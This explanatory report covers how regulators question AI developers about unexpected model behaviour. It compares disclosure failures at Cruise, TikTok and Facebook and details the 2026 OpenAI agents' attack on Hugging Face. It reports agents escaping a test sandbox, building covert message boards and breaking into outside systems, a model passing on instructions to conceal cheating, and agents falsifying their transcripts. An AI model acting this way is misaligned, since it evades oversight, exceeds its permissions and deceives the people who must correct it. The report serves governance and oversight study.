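# How regulators question AI developers about unexpected model behaviour, and how far the answers can be relied on

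## What regulators can ask, and why the developer knows first

AI developers train and test their models for months, and use them for their own coding and research, often well before any customer has access. More and more of these models run as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and with little human supervision. Occasionally a model or agent shows unexpected internal behaviour, meaning it does something at this stage that its developer neither intended nor predicted. To find out about such behaviour, governments depend mostly on the developer's self-report, which is any account the developer gives to a regulator or the public.

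Some of this behaviour is minor. Models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Other incidents have affected other people's systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from the outside, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

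### Where the evidence lies

To explain something like the visa forms, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and a list of its tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) names activity logs, system documentation and information about tools as the evidence that matters. In a developer's own test, nearly all of this is stored on the developer's machines, as is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary language as it works.

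Outsiders have only partial records of what an agent did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the agent's record and the affected company has only its own system logs. Those logs might show that somebody submitted a form at a certain minute, but they would not show why, or whether other agents were doing the same thing elsewhere.

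*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that regulators hear about a product on the market from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, while a system that stays inside the company generates no such signals. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Its claim about signals seems slightly too strong given the events of 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from the developers. But outsiders could detect those incidents because the agents had interacted with something outside the company. If a model hides a mistake from the engineer supervising it, outsiders have nothing to find.

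The developer's own evidence has gaps too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop found that ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour, and that incidents are hard to reproduce afterwards because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. A regulator that asks late may therefore find that no record of the behaviour exists. The chain of thought is also becoming a poorer source of evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its flagship model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

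### Six ways to get an answer

Regulators have six instruments, and they differ most in who makes the first move.

| Instrument | Who starts it | What it yields | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary briefing: the developer tells officials about an event without any duty to do so | Usually the developer | An account in the developer's own words of the events it picks | Omissions usually carry no penalty; a knowing, material lie to a US federal agency is a crime |
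| Information request: a regulator's formal written question, which the company may or may not have to answer | The regulator | Answers to the questions asked, sometimes with documents | Depends on the law behind the request |
| Compulsory demand: an information request backed by law, such as a subpoena or the US Federal Trade Commission's civil investigative demand | The regulator | Internal documents, data and written answers | A court can order the company to comply; knowing falsehoods can bring prosecution |
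| Incident report: a notice that a law or agreement requires after a defined kind of event | The developer, once the event has happened | Notice of one event, without the regulator having to ask | A fine, if a law imposes the duty and the event fits the definition |
| Self-certification: the developer's statement that it meets a rule or follows its published safety policy | The developer, often on a timetable set by law | A claim about conduct in general, with little on single events | A fine under the law concerned, or a case for deceiving the public |
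| Record check: a comparison of the developer's account with logs, transcripts, video or internal documents | The regulator, an outside investigator or the developer | Confirmation of the account, or a contradiction | The check is how the error comes to light |

Briefings are easy to arrange, but the company sets the agenda. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published a document asking developers to share incidents and near-misses with the government. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the document as voluntary, except where the law already requires reporting.

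Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can often obtain detailed material on request, but they have to know what to request and from whom. Their example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The department would still miss any developer it did not know to ask. Unexpected behaviour makes the problem worse, because the regulator has to ask about an event it has not heard of. It can ask a broad question, such as whether any agent has entered an outside system without permission since May, but the answer will cover only what the company's own search found.

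Incident reporting gives regulators information without their having to ask for it, but it requires a definition of what must be reported. The NIST workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notification to a government body about a "qualifying" incident. The October document, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. So if an attacker plants a hidden command in a web page and an agent steals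 data as a result, the theft falls outside the definition, even if it surprised the developer.

Self-certification gives regulators more information about policy than about events. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules. Readers can learn from such a document what the company has undertaken to do, but they would need the logs to check whether it did so on a particular night in July.

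The record check is the only instrument that goes beyond the developer's word, but the developer normally supplies the records. GovAI describes the outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents as voluntary and limited in scope, and notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation. An investigator who sees only the logs a company has selected can confirm that the company's account fits them, but not that it is complete.

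### What the law left to the companies in 2026

*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), published by Reuters in mid-September, describes the legal position in the United States. No federal law dealt specifically with the developers of highly capable models, and no general duty required them to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Existing disclosure duties had other purposes. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days after the company itself determines that the incident is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data.

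The visa forms case shows how narrow these duties are, because neither obviously applied. Anthropic was not a listed company (it filed for a public offering only in October), and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic told the government anyway. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

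Ten weeks later, governments had asked for more but legislated little. In October a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and, as Hoefer recounts, then put an official in charge of designing a process for this. Bills in Congress for mandatory incident reporting and independent audits had not become law when Tam reviewed them in *United States* in late November. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, published on 30 November by the Center for European Policy Analysis, still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a breakout. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will from 2027, but in Fischer and Presta's reading no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission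 that supervises general-purpose AI models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, though Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the company had to.

Companies therefore chose when to disclose incidents and whom to tell, and their choices were sometimes odd. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

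### Four steps from an event to a reliable report

A regulator can rely on self-reports only if developers notice the event, judge it reportable, report it completely and on time, and report it truthfully. Some events are lost at each step, and the losses compound. As an invented example, if developers notice 70% of the events a regulator would want to know about, judge 60% of those reportable, report 80% of those completely and on time, and are truthful in 90% of those reports, the regulator gets complete, timely and truthful reports of about 30% of the events.

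0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.3024

Out of 100 events, the regulator gets a correct report of about 30. No single share looks scandalous, and the regulator would probably not suspect that the total is so low. If every event that a developer judges reportable leads to a report, correct or not, then 42 reports arrive and 72% of them are correct. An audit of those 42 reports would suggest that the industry is fairly reliable, but it would miss the other 58 events. With these invented numbers, perfect truthfulness would raise the total from 30 to about 34, while perfect judgement about what to report would raise it to about 50.

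Nobody knows the real shares, because the total number of events is unknown. When OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in September 2026, it warned that they were not evidence of how often such misbehaviour occurs. However, there is some evidence on the first three steps.

AiNews reports that OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of its coding agents' internal runs, and that the system caught every incident staff had reported, plus others that would have gone undetected. This does not show how many incidents the monitor itself misses. The detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery, can be long. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

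The "wiki incident" illustrates the second step. OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, in activity that outside researchers traced back to mid-May 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks and kept it secret. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that the episode resembled misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) it had already described, and that there was no clear standard for reporting such cases. The point about standards is fair. OpenAI has since adopted a framework under which employees flag cases and safety teams investigate them, but the company still decides which to publish.

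Completeness and timing are easier to measure. Manifold Security, a vendor, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause and 12% with the exact model and version. These are public disclosures rather than notices to regulators, and the list cannot include incidents that never became public. The 70 days also combine the detection lag with the reporting lag, the time between discovery and notice to the authority or victim concerned. The Australian case shows why the two should be separated. OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the breach, by TechRadar's count, and a month after discovering it, by Fischer and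 Presta's, so on those figures most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach.

### Concealment and ignorance

Truthfulness, the fourth step, is the hardest to observe because a lie and an honest error can be worded identically. The statement "We are aware of no other incidents" is false if the people who sign it have read an engineer's memo about one. If nobody has searched the logs, the statement is true but gives the regulator almost no information. Large companies also have cases in between, where a log records an incident but no one has opened it, or a researcher has read the log but the lawyers drafting the answer never asked her.

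The error can come from the model itself. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes a case, among those OpenAI published in September, in which an unreleased model passed on instructions during training to conceal instances of cheating. A developer that relied on a model's own summary of its work could give a regulator a false account in good faith.

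In the wiki incident, OpenAI knew and stayed silent, which fits neither description. Silence is not a false report when no rule requires a notice and no official has asked. This is one reason for a regulator to send an information request even to a company it expects to be evasive, because if the company answers, it must either disclose the event or make a statement that somebody can later prove wrong.

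Legal penalties do more to prevent concealment than ignorance. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can pursue deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella say an AI company might commit these by concealing known dangers or by making claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate. Concealment requires knowledge of the danger, but their wording leaves open whether an inaccurate claim does too. Penalties for deception don't help a developer find problems its monitoring missed. That takes better logs and someone with a reason to read them. To tell whether a company hid a problem or missed it, a regulator needs dated internal records of when an alert went off, who opened it and whom they told. Companies rarely volunteer these records but can be legally compelled to produce them.

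## Cruise, TikTok and Facebook: companies penalised for incomplete or wrong answers

Dated internal records are public for Cruise, a robotaxi company that was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise briefed officials the next day, but several of them did not learn about the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator in January 2024, draws on more than 205,000 documents and on interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its timeline lets readers compare what staff knew at a given hour with what they told each agency.

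### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

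A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the road, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee understood that night what it meant. At 3:45 a.m. a director who had studied the car's data posted in the company's incident channel, which had 77 employees, that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. The crisis team discussed this at 6 a.m. Staff received the car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, at 6:28, and the senior leadership discussed the car's movement at 6:45.

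Cruise therefore took about six hours to notice the problem, far less than the weeks or months detection took in some of the AI incidents of 2026. Its failures all came after that.

### What officials and reporters heard

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each meeting on 3 October and then wait for questions. For their meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, they had also prepared an answer about the car's second movement. According to notes from the preparatory call, a company lawyer called that movement the "biggest issue". But the presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned what the officials had missed. Another company lawyer later wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the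 car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete version.

Cruise sent NHTSA that version at 1:40 p.m. At 2:37 it filed the incident report that federal rules require within a day of a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), the form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left out everything after the first stop, so the report contradicted the evidence it had sent about an hour earlier. The paralegal who drafted the report said he didn't know about the dragging. He had sent his draft for approval to three colleagues, including the lawyer who had called the movement the biggest issue.

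In a second report, due after ten days, Cruise stated that there were no updates. (NHTSA dates this report to 11 October, Quinn Emanuel to 10 October.) The paralegal had asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or of the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her condition, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the report before Cruise submitted it. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, after GM urged it to do so.

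Accounts still differ on how much of the video Cruise showed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage shown on 3 October ended with the first stop. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video multiple times, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended the meeting, backed the DMV. One Cruise employee at the meeting shared the DMV's recollection. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer and could not establish which version he had played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played the full video, and that a faulty connection may well have hidden the end of it. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

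The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, learned of the accident by telephone. In a sworn declaration filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), one of its analysts recalled that Cruise's employee told her the car had stopped immediately after the collision. She also swore that he had not offered her any video. He disputes this, and internal messages from before the disagreement give his account some support.

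In the *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023), a second commission analyst states that she then sent Cruise a formal data request on 5 October. Cruise replied on 19 October, the day the answer was due, and wrote that the car had attempted "to achieve a minimal risk condition (MRC) by pulling out of the lane". MRC is the regulators' term for a safe, controlled stop, so each word of the answer was defensible, but the answer did not reveal that a woman was under the car at the time. Cruise attached the full video, which someone at the commission had to watch to find this out.

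Cruise gave reporters the worst account. It showed them a 21-second clip that ended at about the moment of impact, and told them on background that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. Staff had drafted that line shortly after midnight, before they knew it was wrong. They were still giving it out on the afternoon of 3 October, though senior communications staff by then knew it was wrong, and dropped it only on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise chose not to respond. Forbes published the dragging claim the next day and attributed it to a local politician.

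### How the agencies found out

Cruise's last meeting of 3 October was with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. This time the video played without connection problems. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the video was replayed at the official's request. An official then asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video before, and one of those two described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

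Cruise had not decided to treat these officials differently, but they could see the recording properly and so learned of the dragging. The DMV found out later, from another government agency that it has not named. It wrote to Cruise on 10 October to demand the full video. Three days later Cruise showed it a new nine-minute edit that left out the camera angles showing the movement most clearly. The DMV insisted on the original and received it the same day.

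NHTSA had been quicker because it asked for a copy of the file on the morning of 3 October, before its meeting with Cruise ended. A regulator that only watches evidence on a company's screen has no copy to check afterwards, and in this case even Cruise could not reconstruct what the DMV had seen.

### Blunder or deceit

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. Early news reports had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and executives became fixated on correcting them. One wrote that the company was "under siege". Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to city officials the same afternoon,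 which it would have been unlikely to do if it had meant to hide what happened from the DMV.

However, two interviewees had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting was relieved that nobody had asked about the movement, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel answers that relief afterwards does not prove a plan beforehand. That is fair, but a person who is relieved that a regulator has missed something knows that the regulator has missed it, and is choosing to stay silent if they don't then disclose it.

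The review also had limits. The firm interviewed no regulators, and Cruise's incident database could show who had opened it but not which photographs they had looked at. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the admission in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). The charge concerned the one-day crash report.

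These accounts are hard to reconcile, but it may be possible. The criminal charge covers intent to influence an investigation, which is broader than intent to hide a fact permanently. A company that leaves out the dragging to keep attention on the other driver arguably has the first intent, even if it expects the agency to watch the video eventually. The admission was also part of a negotiated settlement, and no court tested the evidence. Still, Cruise had strong reason to resist the word "intent", and the prosecutors had seen privileged documents and could interview witnesses. I would be wary of any company-commissioned review that clears the company of intent, even one as detailed and as critical of its client as this one.

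### The penalties

The DMV acted first, on 24 October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's two driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing, effective immediately. The suspension had no end date and left Cruise only its permit for testing with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The fines came eight to thirteen months after the accident.

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Reason |
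|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles, and failure to disclose the second movement |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting | Dragging omitted from the one-day and ten-day reports |
| November 2024 | U.S. Attorney's Office | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False record in a federal investigation |

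Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In January 2024 a judge at the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, the daily fine of $7,500 multiplied by the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, which the regulator described as the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024). Chiem (2024), in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, dates the settlement's approval to 20 June.

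Besides paying a penalty under the federal settlement, Cruise reviewed all its earlier crash reports and found four others that lacked necessary details about the role of its software. None of these crashes had caused a severe injury, but the incomplete reports suggest that the October 2023 omission was not an isolated lapse. Cruise also had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations, and NHTSA could extend the order for a third year.

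Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold off on pursuing the criminal charge as long as Cruise keeps to the terms. They showed Cruise some leniency, despite its lack of candour in 2023, because in 2024 it published its internal investigation, handed over some privileged documents and made witnesses available.

### TikTok's figures and Facebook's forecast

Cruise's most serious written failures were in reports that the rules required it to file without being asked, whereas TikTok and Facebook gave wrong answers to regulators' questions.

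Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wanted to tell parents how well video platforms protect children. In 2023 it sent TikTok a formal information request that included questions about the use of Family Pairing, the app's parental controls. TikTok supplied figures in September. In December it told Ofcom that the figures were inaccurate and that it was investigating the cause. Ofcom did not receive accurate data until March 2024, and those data were partial. By then it had delayed its child safety report and removed the details about TikTok's controls.

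In July 2024, Ofcom announced a £1.875 million fine for TikTok. It criticised the company for inadequate checks on its data and for being slow to report the problem, but did not accuse it of lying. TikTok's UK company, whose accounts cover much of its European business, had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2023, so the fine was roughly 0.05% of that.

Facebook gave the European Commission a wrong answer in 2014, when it was seeking approval to buy WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two services' user data. Facebook said, both in its merger notification and in reply to an information request, that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission cleared the deal that October.

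In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service, under which it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission reopened the question and found that matching the accounts had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.4% of the company's 2016 revenue of $27.6 billion. The law allowed up to 1%. Facebook said that its errors had not been intentional, but it accepted the finding. The approval of the merger stood, because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts. The EU's AI Act has its own fines for misleading answers.

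The regulators learned of all three errors from later disclosures, not from reading the answers more closely. TikTok corrected its own figures, WhatsApp announced a product change that contradicted Facebook's earlier claim, and another agency told the DMV about the dragging in the Cruise case. Facebook's error took nearly two years to emerge, and might have taken longer if the company had not wanted to use the capability it had denied having.

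TikTok paid a fine after correcting itself, so a more cynical firm might conclude that keeping quiet would have been better. Ofcom would presumably reply that TikTok had a duty to check the figures before sending them, and to speak up sooner once it had doubts. But if regulators want companies to correct their answers, the penalty for an error that a company promptly corrects has to be clearly smaller than the penalty for one that somebody else finds.

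### Which penalty made silence costly

Cruise's three fines total $2,112,500, or about $2,200 for each of the 950 vehicles it recalled in November 2023. That seems unlikely to change the habits of a company of its size. The loss of its permits was more serious. Within days, Cruise had halted its driverless cars across the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. By January, eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators had left.

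The order of events also suggests that the permit suspension prompted Cruise to correct its crash report. On 13 October NHTSA told Cruise that it was worried about the dragging, and on 16 October DMV officials accused the company of misleading them. Cruise's staff called their contacts to insist that they had shown the full video, but left the crash report unchanged. The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day, and by 1 November its chief legal officer was telling staff that the most important thing was "to be complete and accurate". Cruise sent NHTSA the corrected report two days later. Pressure from GM played a part, but GM had much more to worry about after the suspension. The fines came too late to have influenced the correction, although other companies may have learned something from them.

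This doesn't prove that the DMV would not have suspended the permits if Cruise had been candid. One of its two grounds was that the cars were unsafe around an injured pedestrian, which was true whatever Cruise had told it. There is some evidence that Cruise's silence also mattered. A political consultant told Cruise on 23 October that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the full video. That account is third-hand and comes from a company with an interest in the matter. But NHTSA, which had received the video on the first day, opened an investigation and did not order the cars off the road.

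A regulator's power to suspend a permit also gives a company a reason to withhold information. On the morning of the DMV briefing, the department's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet, in a meeting arranged before the accident. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone stayed silent to protect that plan. Still, a company risks its business by disclosing a dangerous fault or by being caught concealing one. Concealment is riskier than disclosure only when the regulator is likely to find out, as it was after an accident on a public street with police, firefighters and nine cameras present.

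Ofcom and the Commission could not make a comparable threat in these cases. TikTok could go on operating in Britain, and Facebook kept WhatsApp, which it had agreed to buy for $19 billion. AI developers in the United States and the EU are closer to the position of TikTok and Facebook than to that of Cruise, because they need no permit to train a model or run it internally.

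## The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, told by the company and by outsiders

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to run the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 it was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers, and the other was a research model that only a few employees used. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had broken in. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

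Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside view based on OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that misbehave.

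### From the test to the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared a service called Artifactory, from which they could install software.

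Some of the tasks seem to be impossible, as 198 of them have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

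Published accounts give different starting dates because they count from different events. The outside investigation covered the period from 26 June, when agents first took administrator control of Artifactory. According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, after a rebuild of Artifactory had briefly shut them out. Hugging Face's earliest recovered trace dates from 02:28 on 9 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July according to OpenAI's table, or at about 04:40 according to Wijk and colleagues, who reconstructed the times from the agents' transcripts. So the agents left the test environment on 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

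One discrepancy remains, over when the agents first ran code in an outside sandbox. They took over the sandbox on 9 July and later used it as a base for the attack. It belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, who had left it open to anyone on the internet, according to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer that Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenAI dates the first code the agents ran there to 08:30, while Hugging Face's timeline lists a command on an outside sandbox at 04:01. If both mean the same sandbox, Hugging Face's records show the agents active there more than four hours earlier than OpenAI's do.

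| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages on Artifactory and reached the internet through it, during training | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue |
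| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and set up a new message board | OpenAI's report records no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing who was responsible |
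| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the missed warnings as the main news in OpenAI's report. The clearest warning was an alert on 27 June. Staff who investigated it found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

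After the outage a week later, responders found that agents had created their own user account on Artifactory and installed tools for running commands. The responders fixed the flaw involved and reported it to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. But the incident response leaders did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again within about a day.

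The delay may also have allowed training to reinforce the research model's bad behaviour. OpenAI writes that the agents behind the new message board had trained during the weeks when the old one was available. When it later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. It also found several cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their task.

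An alert on 19 July eventually led OpenAI to discover its role in the attack on Hugging Face. It went off because agents in a later run were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders searched the files that the agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the attack, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced that name.

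Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell law enforcement about the intrusion. It had done so by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report covers its dealings with Hugging Face, JFrog and its advisers, but mentions no briefing to any authority. It omits even OpenAI's notice to the AI Office, which later sent the company questions. Readers can therefore work out how long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face (less than a day after finding the link) and the public (about a day), but not how long it took to tell governments.

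### What the outsiders were allowed to see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI in three visits, and the evidence they received changed a great deal between them.

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, with the agents' chains of thought, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When the researchers asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. In their first draft, the researchers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

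During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers tested whether the transcripts were complete. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, the researchers could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them.

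The extra visits mattered because the researchers discovered only on the third that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, its report would probably have missed this. OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying the fuller set when it could have published sooner without it. But the first selection covered less than a third of the activity, even though OpenAI was apparently trying to help. A regulator that receives a selection of logs would be wise to run the same kind of test.

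OpenAI's terms were fairly restrictive:

- OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. It had asked for one of these itself, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.
- It could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to 30, although the researchers' private report had contained over 100.
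- It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model, how large the agents' budgets were, and how often their sandboxes reset.
- The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, though they spoke to nine of its staff in some depth.

In return, the researchers could describe these terms publicly and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flag in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and they changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

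METR and Redwood write that they worried a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their findings. Unlike Quinn Emanuel in the Cruise case, they had no paying client, but they need companies to keep letting them in, which may be almost as strong a reason to be gentle.

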